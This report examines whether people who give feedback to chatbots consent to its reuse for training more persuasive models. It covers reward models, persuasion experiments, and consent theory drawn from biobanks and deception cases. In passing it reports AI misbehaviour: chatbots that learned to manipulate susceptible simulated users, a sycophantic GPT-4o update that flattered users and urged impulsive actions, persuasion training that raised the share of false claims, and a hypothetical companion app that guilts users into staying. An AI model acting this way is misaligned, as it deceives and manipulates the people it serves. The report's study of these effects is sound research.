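# Consent for reusing human feedback to train more persuasive AI models

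## How human feedback is collected and reused to train AI models

Companies train AI chatbots partly on the reactions of their users. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time, and developers adjust it until people prefer its answers. This requires feedback data, meaning the ratings, choices, corrections, conversations and before-and-after measures of opinion that people produce and developers can use to train a model. A contributor is anyone whose feedback data a developer uses. Contributors may be ordinary users, or annotators whom a company pays to rate, write or correct a model's outputs, or participants in research that an ethics committee has reviewed.

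A developer can keep feedback data, relabel it and train another model on it years later, including a model designed to change people's minds. Whether the contributors' original permission covers such training is a question of informed consent, and very little has been published on it for feedback data. Medical researchers have debated a similar problem for much longer, because they store donated blood and tissue for studies that nobody has thought of yet.

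### The sources of feedback data

The most familiar source of human feedback is the pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons under a chatbot's answer. When a user of the chatbot Claude clicks one, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, though it removes the link to the user's account before using the material, according to its help page *Is my data used for training*. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* explains that trained teams review the thumbs together with the queries, uploads and replies attached to them. Companies can also use the clicks directly in training. OpenAI used them as an additional training signal for a short-lived ChatGPT update in April 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

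A second source of feedback is people's choices between two answers to the same question. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says such comparisons are popular mainly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two replies and asks which is better. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures for each request, and the company trains on the user's choice. Some developers ask for finer judgements, such as a rating on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but they commonly reduce these to a win or loss before training. The winning answer only has to look better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

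Users also produce feedback data without clicking anything. When they rephrase a question, complain or ask for clarification, they are commenting on the previous answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for such implicit feedback and tried to train on it. The content of users' remarks helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Conversations are therefore a noisier signal than ratings, but they are plentiful and require no extra effort from users. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that a study of privacy policies found six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models.

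The companies' disclosures for recent models fit that finding. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex as possible training material, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a chat or coding session may enter training if the user sends feedback on it or otherwise chooses to allow it.

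Much of the most valuable feedback data comes from paid annotation. Lambert describes a market in which AI companies order comparisons from specialist vendors, who recruit and manage the annotators. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000, and the buyer often discards a good part of the early batches as unusable. The two companies therefore set the terms for how the buyer may use the data, and an annotator would not normally be a party to them. AI models now produce many of the ratings that people once did, at far lower cost, but the leading developers still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

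Public comparison sites gather the same kind of choice from volunteers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes before seeing the models' names. The site turns the votes into a ranking. It also removes identifying details from conversations and shares the conversations with the companies that make the models and in public research datasets. Under Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025), developers may receive prompts and votes for "evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services", and the site does not necessarily control what they do with them. A visitor who votes to compare two models may therefore also be supplying training material to the makers of both.

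The last source, and the one closest to persuasion, is studies that measure people's opinions before and after they talk with a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had tens of thousands of adults in the UK rate their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation. The data from such a study include the text of each conversation and a number for how far the person's opinion moved, but no judgments of the chatbot's answers.

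### From choices to a reward model

Developers use feedback data to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers, including answers that nobody has compared. Lambert describes the usual way to build one. The developer adds a small component to a language model so that it reads a question together with an answer and returns a single number instead of writing text.

At first these numbers are close to meaningless. Training gives them a meaning by way of the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons of any kind and which Arena also uses to rank whole models. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

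P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores mean even odds, and a score gap of 1 in favour of A gives A a probability of about 73%. Only the gap counts. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a score on its own does not certify an answer as good; it places the answer above or below other answers to the same question.

Developers then train the reward model on the recorded choices. For each pair, the software scores both answers, converts the difference into a probability that the person chose answer A, and compares that probability with the person's choice. If the model gave A a 73% probability and the person chose A, the penalty is small. If the person chose B, the penalty is larger, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that B's score rises relative to A's. Developers usually go through the data only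 once, because repeated passes tend to make the model memorise particular pairs. After training, the reward model can estimate which of two answers people would prefer, even when no person has seen either.

The formula does not record why a person made a choice. One annotator may pick an answer because it is accurate, another because it is polite, and a third because it agrees with her politics, but all three choices count the same way. The reward model learns whatever patterns distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

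Developers put a reward model to work in two ways. In the first, they change the weights of the chatbot's language model, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. OpenAI gives a plain account of the procedure, which is a form of reinforcement learning: the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate the responses, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. A real training run combines several signals with different weights, of which users' approval may be only one. A simpler variant has the model write a batch of answers to each prompt, often ten to thirty, keeps those with the highest scores, and trains the model further on them. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.)

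The second way, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Each time a user writes something, the system generates several candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues applied this to persuasion. At every turn, their system generated at least twelve replies and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This matters for consent because an operator can make a system more persuasive without retraining the model that writes the replies, even when that model belongs to another company and the operator can't change its weights. The contributors' data has still been used to train the reward model that picks the reply.

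### One conversation, two labels

Reuse means using feedback data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. This can take little work, as a hypothetical record shows. A woman asks a chatbot whether a planned charge for driving into her city centre would hurt small shops, and mentions that she intends to vote against it. The chatbot answers with figures from cities where shops kept their customers after a similar charge began. She gives the answer a thumbs-up, asks two more questions, and ends by saying she will probably vote for the charge.

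A developer who wants a more helpful assistant stores a conversation with the label "the user liked this answer". With enough of these records, a reward model learns to score answers by how well people like them. A year later, another team relabels the same text "the user changed their mind". A reward model trained on this second label gives high scores to replies after which people tend to change their view. Developers who use those scores to train a chatbot or filter its replies are training or selecting for persuasion. The two labels will often favour different answers, because a reader may like a balanced reply that doesn't change her vote and be slightly annoyed by a one-sided reply that does.

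An annotator or another language model could infer the second label from the woman's last message without anyone going back to her, much as Liu and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in old logs. A label inferred this way is weaker evidence than opinion ratings taken before and after the conversation, because people say they agree for many reasons, including to end a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had before-and-after ratings, and trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the person's belief would change.

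Removing a user's name from her feedback does not prevent its reuse to train a more persuasive model. Privacy measures such as cutting the link to her account are worth having because they protect her from identification, but training the reward model requires only the text that persuaded her and a record that it did.

Persuasion, in the neutral sense, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. A doctor who talks a patient into a vaccination is persuading them, and so is a friend who makes a good argument or an advertiser who sells a product. The word covers both honest and dishonest methods, while manipulation refers more narrowly to methods that get around a person's judgement. Any chatbot that answers questions well will change some beliefs, even if it wasn't built to persuade. With the second label, the developer rewards the change of mind itself, which under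 the first label is only a side effect of an answer the user liked.

### Informed consent and the example of biobanks

Informed consent is a standard from medicine and research on human beings, and accounts of it usually name four elements. The first is disclosure, which means telling the person what will happen, for what purpose, and with what risks. The person must also understand this information. They must choose freely, without threats or undue pressure, and with a real possibility of refusing. Finally, they must give permission through an act such as signing a form or ticking a box, since silence alone is a poor sign of agreement. One element can be present while another is missing. The woman in the example acted freely when she clicked the thumbs-up icon, but the click doesn't show whether anyone had told her about a use in persuasion training or whether she would have understood the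 description.

Disclosure is the first element of consent that reuse makes difficult, because a company cannot describe a purpose it has not yet conceived. In the example, a new purpose can appear in the year between the two labels.

Biobanks have faced this difficulty since well before chatbots existed. A biobank stores biological samples, usually human blood, tissue or saliva, together with health information, for researchers to use in many different studies. UK Biobank, one of the largest, recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and plans to follow their health for at least thirty years. Nobody could have listed for those volunteers every study that scientists would want to run on their samples in 2030, so a biobank has to ask permission for uses it can describe only in outline, or find a way to ask again later.

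Biobanks have tried several forms of consent, including one permission for a described range of research, a menu of purposes, and continuing contact with donors. These were designed for medical research, so applying them to feedback data is an argument by analogy. One difference is that people who give blood to a biobank know they are donating something, while a person who tells a chatbot that it has changed her mind may think she is only having a conversation.

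## Evidence that feedback can make a model more persuasive

The best evidence that feedback data can make a model more persuasive comes from the UK opinion study described above, which *Science* published in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference, in points on the 100-point scale, between the average final ratings of people who talked to these models and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

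Even models with no special training changed people's opinions. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted average opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted opinion by about 9. Conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The researchers then tested how much feedback data could add to effects of this size.

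### Training models to persuade

The study's reward model was trained on conversations from the first experiment. It then picked each reply from 12 drafts in the second experiment and from 20 in the third. Participants were randomly assigned to receive either these selected replies or ordinary replies from the model that wrote the drafts, so a difference between the two groups is an effect of the reward model.

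Among open models, whose weights anyone can download, selection added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3 points, or about a third. The effect of one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. The comparison somewhat overstates what the small model can do alone, because the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o.

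Selection helped the proprietary models of OpenAI and xAI much less. It had no detectable effect in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third, for a combined gain of about 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write such similar drafts that choosing among them makes little difference. They also regard their figures as a lower bound, because the reward model only compared drafts written under the same instructions. Choosing among drafts written under different instructions might well help, but they didn't test this.

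The researchers also tried imitation, training the open models to copy 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, but the gain was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They don't settle why. One plausible reason is that some people would have moved whatever the model wrote, so a model that copies successful conversations learns useless replies along with useful ones. The reward model, by contrast, learned from a graded outcome and could rank one reply above another. The value of feedback data for persuasion therefore depends heavily on how a developer uses it.

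On the open models, selecting replies with the reward model added about one checkable factual claim per conversation. Across the study, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect roughly 0.3 points larger. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence also worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Feedback therefore seems to increase persuasion at least partly by increasing the amount of argument in the replies.

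Some of that argument was false. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points on the open models, while the failed imitation training raised it by 4.9 points. To test whether falsehood itself persuades, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff helped run the experiments, suggests that a model that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. The training label would not prevent this, because it records whether an opinion moved but not whether the reasons were true.

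The researchers also estimated the effects of combining every method that works. Under the most persuasive conditions, the persuasive effect averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

Giving models information about the person they were trying to persuade added little. The researchers supplied the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, education, party and other personal details. They used this information in instructions, imitation training and the reward model. On average it added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1. For contributors, this means that most of the persuasive value of their data remains when a developer removes their names and all other personal details.

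### Training with no persuasive aim

Most chatbot developers want answers that users like, but pursuing that aim may still produce a model that influences people. In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify those users and behaved normally with the rest. The experiment showed that rewarding approval can teach a chatbot to manipulate, but because no real users took part, it did not show whether any chatbot product had learned to do so.

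A related problem appeared in a product already in public use, GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that turned out to be markedly sycophantic, meaning that the model tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own good. By OpenAI's account, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

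The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the ratings carry a tenth of the main signal's weight, the frank answer still wins by 0.8 points. At equal weight, the flattering answer wins by one point, and training pushes the model towards it even though the main signal hasn't changed.

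OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Their reaction was weak reassurance, because the training had partly rewarded user approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

This episode is good evidence that ordinary feedback can change how a widely used model responds to people. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because a sycophantic model mostly strengthens views its user already holds, and OpenAI published no measurements of changed beliefs. The explanation for the change is also OpenAI's own early assessment, in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one likely contributor among several.

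The UK experiments did measure persuasiveness in models whose developers had trained them for general use. Hackenburg and colleagues compared OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which were equal in scale but differed in post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. That difference was larger than the average gain from the researchers' deliberate persuasion training, and larger than the 3.2 points they would predict from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used to build a model. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

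Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI was aiming for persuasion. The comparison shows that general training can make a model much more persuasive as a side effect. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training changed between the two versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from user feedback. The thumbs signal in the April update can't be the cause, because the March version came before it.

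More recent models also differ in how persuasive they are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok was the least. These are general-purpose assistants, so choices their developers made for reasons other than persuasion may explain part of the differences.

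### How persuasive AI is now

By 2026, AI could persuade people better than expert human persuaders could. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared commercial models with several groups of human persuaders in written conversations about UK policy. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

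The AI's lead came largely from how fast it produced material. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had since received extra coaching. This fits the earlier finding that persuasion rises with the number of claims.

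In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also describes sizable effects on political behaviour. However, changes in opinion and behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a reward model trained on opinion ratings may be poor at predicting what gets people to act.

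Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new choice about four and a half months later.

A field experiment gives stronger reason to doubt AI's influence in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy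 question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit down for a political argument.

The 21-point result leaves little doubt that an AI can persuade people, but the experiment raises doubt about how often people will give it the chance. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to persuasion. The finding is therefore more reassuring about a general assistant with a hidden slant than about a fundraising or campaign chatbot, if people agree to talk to it knowing that it is there to persuade them.

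*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's superhuman performance in persuasion studies has not turned into visible influence outside them. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold conversations with members of the public, but these reports give little evidence of whether the conversations succeed. How much current systems change opinion outside studies remains uncertain, and the effects measured in studies with paid participants are probably near the high end of what AI persuaders achieve.

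### Training against simulated listeners

A developer may not need people to supply all of this training data, because a second language model can play the listener. The developer rewards the model being trained when it shifts the simulated listener's view in the intended direction, and can run thousands of these conversations without recruiting anyone.

If a listener agrees after six exchanges, the outcome alone doesn't show which of the model's replies helped. Yu and colleagues used one solution in 2025 when training models for social conversation: they had another language model judge every remark afterwards. This is expensive, and the judge is not the listener being persuaded.

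In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) question the listener instead. They give each simulated listener a hidden profile, such as a strongly held belief or a dislike of pressure, and rules for how it reacts to repetition and pushing. After every exchange, they make a temporary copy of the conversation and use it to ask the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal. The persuader never sees the questions or the answers.

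For each question, the software subtracts the probability that the listener answers "no" from the probability that it answers "yes". The average of the three results, B, lies between −1 and 1. The reward for the persuader's reply at turn t is half the change since the previous turn:

reward at turn t = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

A reply that raises the average from 0.1 to 0.5 earns a reward of 0.2, and one that annoys the listener earns a negative reward. The persuader also receives a larger reward or penalty at the end, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for refusal. This discourages it from pleasing the listener indefinitely without asking for a decision.

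The researchers trained a small open model this way on 1,800 invented scenarios and tested it on 120 others about topics such as health, money and personal relationships. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of the test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the strongest version trained without the questions and 25.8% for the best model without persuasion training. Outright refusals were uncommon for every system, and the improvement came mainly from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision.

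These successes were with simulated people, who follow rules that the researchers drew from psychological theory. The trained model also did well with listeners played by other language models, but that does not show it can persuade a person who is tired, has heard the argument before or leaves the conversation. A developer would need to test it in conversations with real people to find out whether the skill carries over.

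If it does carry over, a company could train a persuasive model without asking contributors for before-and-after opinion data. But developers normally also use human feedback to adjust the language models that play the listeners, so contributors' choices may still indirectly shape how the simulated listeners react. Tracing that influence to any one contributor would be much harder than tracing a conversation used directly.

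### Persuasiveness and harm

Experiments with random assignment provide strong evidence that developers can deliberately use feedback data to make open models more persuasive, and modest evidence that they can do so with the best proprietary models. The evidence that feedback can make models more persuasive by accident is more indirect. General training made GPT-4o more persuasive, and user feedback probably helped make a later version sycophantic, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary user feedback caused a measured rise in persuasiveness in a deployed product. Neither set of evidence settles whether greater persuasiveness causes harm.

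In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. By that standard, a model that wins people over with more facts is persuading them. The distinction gets harder to apply when a fifth or a third of the model's factual claims are wrong, because people can only reject a bad reason if they can tell it is bad. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt that their partner had lied.

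The same ability can serve opposite ends. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models permitted to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after the conversations that promoted the theory. A reward model trained only on changes of mind would reward movement in whichever direction the operator wanted.

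The researchers also found ways to limit the harm. When they told the models to provide only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs that the other conversations had produced.

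## Why consent to "improving the model" may not cover training for persuasion

Feedback that people give to help a company improve its AI model could be used to train a chatbot that raises money for famine relief or one that sells people insurance they don't need. Someone glad to have contributed to the first might be appalled to have contributed to the second. Whether contributors would have agreed therefore depends partly on how the system influences people and whose interests it serves.

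### Manipulation and adverse use

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, pressure short of force, or trickery. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a more precise version of the trickery view, defining manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking themselves why they acted as they did. A manipulator may lie, but can also use true statements, such as a well-timed remark that most of the neighbours have already signed a petition.

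This definition covers the method of influence but not who gains from it. This report therefore uses a second term, "adverse use", which is not an established one. It means training a system to influence people like the contributor to serve someone else's ends in ways that harm their own interests. They may lose money, time or health. Harm is harder to identify in politics, because people disagree about which vote would serve a person's interests.

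Five invented systems show that manipulation and adverse use don't always go together.

A charity's chatbot tells people that it is a fundraiser, describes a famine accurately and asks for £10. Some people give because they feel guilty. Susser and colleagues wouldn't call this manipulation, because people who can see an appeal to their guilt can take it into account, though philosophers who define manipulation as bypassing reason might disagree. The request isn't adverse use either, because helping strangers can be one of the donor's own aims, even though she is £10 poorer. That would change if the charity trained the chatbot to extract gifts from people who couldn't afford them.

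Suppose a health service trains an AI assistant to increase vaccination. The assistant infers which patients worry about a grandchild and, without explaining why, mentions babies in hospital when those patients are wavering. This is manipulation even if every statement is true. But the vaccine protects the people who receive it, so the use is not adverse. Susser and colleagues accept that a greater benefit can sometimes justify manipulation, though they would still count the interference with the patient's decision as a harm.

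A phone company's AI sales agent is open about selling and tells customers nothing false. But the company has trained it only to maximise sales, and it has become good at persuading people to buy insurance that duplicates cover they already have. An open sales pitch is not manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, but this is still adverse use because the company gains from purchases that leave its customers worse off.

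Suppose a company trains its companion app to keep users talking. When a user says good night, the app replies that it will be lonely, and she stays up another hour. This is adverse use whether or not the company intended it, because she loses sleep and the company gains. It is less clear whether it is manipulation, because Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent. The company may have rewarded the app only for long conversations, and the app may have learned the guilt-inducing reply in training, much as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study learned which simulated users were susceptible.

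The last system is a persuasive model that a research institute builds only to measure the danger. The institute tests it on volunteers who know they are in a persuasion study, corrects any false claims afterwards, and restricts access to the model. This is neither manipulation nor adverse use. But its reward model could be identical to one a sales company would want, and if the institute handed it over, the same data would serve an adverse use. Contributors therefore need to know who will control a model and for what purpose, as well as how the developer will train it.

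### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on a general permission concerns adverse use, whether or not it is also manipulative. It takes ideas that philosophers developed for medicine, property and sex and carries them over to feedback data:

1. Consent covers a use only if the person asking disclosed the material facts about that use, or those facts were obvious.
2. It is a material fact that the data may train a system for use against people like the contributor.
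3. A request for data to "improve our services" does not convey that fact.
4. So consent to such a request does not cover adverse use.

A material fact is one that would matter to a person's decision to consent. The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each can be challenged.

### Which facts a company must disclose

In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) defends a strict version of the first premise. He argues that consent fails when deception hides a deal breaker, a feature that would make the person refuse. His main subject is lying to someone to get them to have sex, but he also uses everyday cases. In one, a man who loathes Chihuahuas lends his key to a friend who has told him that her Chihuahua is a Great Dane. He has agreed to let a dog into his flat, but not a Chihuahua.

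People don't have to state such limits, or even think of them. Someone who welcomes a friend's dog has not agreed to a visit from a rabid one, even if they never thought about rabies. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user who agrees to "improving the model" may not have agreed to persuasion training, even if they have never heard of it. Dougherty also lets each person decide which features matter, so a company could not answer a user's objection by arguing that most people wouldn't mind.

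An awkward consequence of Dougherty's view is that consent can be invalid because of a fact neither person knows. In his example, Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid, but he excuses Candace because her ignorance was reasonable.

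Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, think consent would be too easy to invalidate if any unknown deal breaker could do so. A person asking for consent normally has a duty to check when there is a good chance that something invalidates it, so near strangers would have to question each other at length before having sex. An AI company would have a heavier burden, because among fifty million users, somebody would object to almost any customer or product that a model might serve, and the company could never finish checking.

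Bromwich and Millum look instead at what the person asking for consent does. In their view, deception invalidates consent when the deceiver controls another person's decision by hiding a fact that the deceiver has reason to think decisive. Their example is a woman who collects $50 for child refugees and plans to keep it. The donor gives freely in one sense, but she has controlled his choice by controlling what he knows. She could not have controlled it by hiding a fact she didn't know herself, which is why Courtney's consent to store the skis can be valid.

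Leaving something out can have the same effect as a lie. Bromwich and Millum describe a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but omits a serious one, so the patient assumes the list is complete. A company could mislead contributors in the same way by listing several harmless uses of their feedback but omitting a sales agent it already plans to build.

In a later article, *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich say that the person asking for consent must disclose whatever they know, have reason to think is relevant to the decision, and could reasonably be expected to tell. The person consenting must understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. Even this standard is a problem for implicit feedback, because a user who complains about an answer may not know that she is giving permission for anything.

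Contributors may not need to read every word of a notice to give valid consent. In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) imagine that Dawn, who wants to join an asthma study, gets bored with the consent form after two minutes and signs it without reading the rest. They argue that her consent may be valid because the researcher gave her a fair opportunity to learn the relevant facts. A company can make a similar defence when users skip its terms, provided that the terms mention the disputed use. But Dawn's form was easy to read, and a company that buries a sentence deep in a long legal document gives its users much less of an opportunity to learn what they are agreeing to.

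Under the revised first premise, a company must disclose only the material facts it knows or has reason to consider. This works well when a company hides an adverse use it already plans. But in the earlier example of the woman and the road charge, nobody had thought of persuasion training when she clicked the thumbs-up icon. The company hid nothing, and her consent was valid for whatever it covered. The remaining question is whether it covered a purpose another team thought of a year later.

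Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, argues that what a person's consent covers depends on evidence about how to interpret it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of a friend who has permission to stay in her summer home and wonders whether he may bring his dog. The owner and the friend must both have reason to accept the evidence as relevant. It includes the customs that guests follow, what the friend knows about the owner, and anything he has a duty to find out, which he can do by asking. How much evidence he needs depends partly on how serious a misunderstanding would be.

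In the woman's case, the evidence is an icon under an answer, the company's description of it and the usual meaning of such icons. This suggests that she was commenting on the answer, perhaps to help the company write better ones. There is little reason to think she was permitting a system to work against people like her. If the company can still contact her, it can ask. The same rule can count against a contributor. Someone who accepts a prominent notice about training sales agents can't later limit her consent by saying she privately meant something narrower.

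Woodard doubts that the rule offers enough guidance, because the two sides will often disagree about which interpretation is reasonable. This is a serious problem when the company profits from a broad interpretation and it alone decides how to interpret the consent. The simplest remedy is to state in the original request that the feedback may be used to train more persuasive models.

Some philosophers would also deny that every hidden deal breaker cancels consent. Neil Manson, whose view Bromwich and Millum dispute, thinks only strong ones do. *Consent and Deception*, a discussion note in the same debate, similarly argues that deception need not seriously undermine consent. If these views are right, a contributor with only a mild objection to persuasion training may have consented validly even though the company misled her. The first premise is therefore safest when applied to uses that many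 contributors would firmly refuse.

### Whether one person's data matters

People have at least two reasons to care about adverse use of their data. They may one day talk to the resulting system themselves, and they may not want to help harm others even if they never use it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a version of the first concern called the autonomy trap. A person exercises control over her data by agreeing to AI training, and the training produces systems that later narrow or steer her choices.

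Even if a company sincerely believes that contributors have no good reason to care, relying on that belief is dangerous, as Bromwich and Millum's account of a notorious experiment shows. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who obtained most of the consents told patients that the injection was a skin test for immunity. The researchers thought it didn't matter that the cells were cancerous, since the body would react to them simply because they were foreign, and they feared that the word "cancer" would frighten people.

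That fear was a reason to think the fact mattered to the patients. If a company avoids the word "persuasion" because it expects users to refuse, it has similar evidence that the use matters to them. The hospital's conduct was far worse than misusing a chatbot rating because it was physically invasive, but both cases raise the question of who decides what is relevant.

A harder objection is that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues learned from 56,283 conversations and made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. Dividing the gain equally gives each conversation a minute share:

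2.32 ÷ 56,283 ≈ 0.00004 points per listener

Nobody could detect such a change. But a developer can use the same reward model on a very large number of people. If effects simply add, the total for a million listeners is

(2.32 ÷ 56,283) × 1,000,000 ≈ 41 points

An ordinary conversation with one of the open models shifted a person's opinion by 7.3 points. One contributor's share therefore equals the effect of between five and six such conversations, spread across so many listeners that none would notice.

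This calculation is only an illustration. It divides the benefit equally among the conversations, although the last thousand probably improved the reward model less than the first thousand. Removing one conversation might change none of the system's replies, or it might change which reply the system sends in a few close cases. The total also doesn't measure harm, since 41 points of movement towards an accurate belief could be a benefit.

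Even so, the objection can't justify ignoring consent altogether. If one contribution is too small to require permission, so is each of the other 56,282, and the developer could take the whole collection without asking anyone. Together, those conversations had a measurable effect. As with voting and pollution, people can care about taking part in a large outcome that their own act barely changes.

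The objection weakens the self-protective reason for refusing, because a contributor who withholds her conversation will still meet almost exactly the same system. Her better reason is that she doesn't want to take part in what the company is doing, and by Dougherty's standard, whether to take part is her decision. Bromwich and Millum would add that the company must have reason to expect that she might care, which it does if it plans to use people's own reactions to sell them things they don't need.

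### What "improvement" tells people

A promise to use feedback to "improve the model" is ambiguous. An assistant that sells more subscriptions is an improvement for the company, but most users who hear that their ratings will improve an assistant probably expect it to become more useful to them. The company can honestly claim that the phrase covers both meanings, but a contributor has reason to say she agreed only to help make the assistant more useful to her.

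Pistilli and Trevelin give an example of how much such a phrase can cover. Users of voice assistants agreed to be recorded, ostensibly to improve the service. Years later they discovered that human contractors had been listening, sometimes to intimate conversations that the devices had recorded by accident. Having people check recordings may well improve speech recognition, but the stated purpose was so vague that users did not expect it to include this practice.

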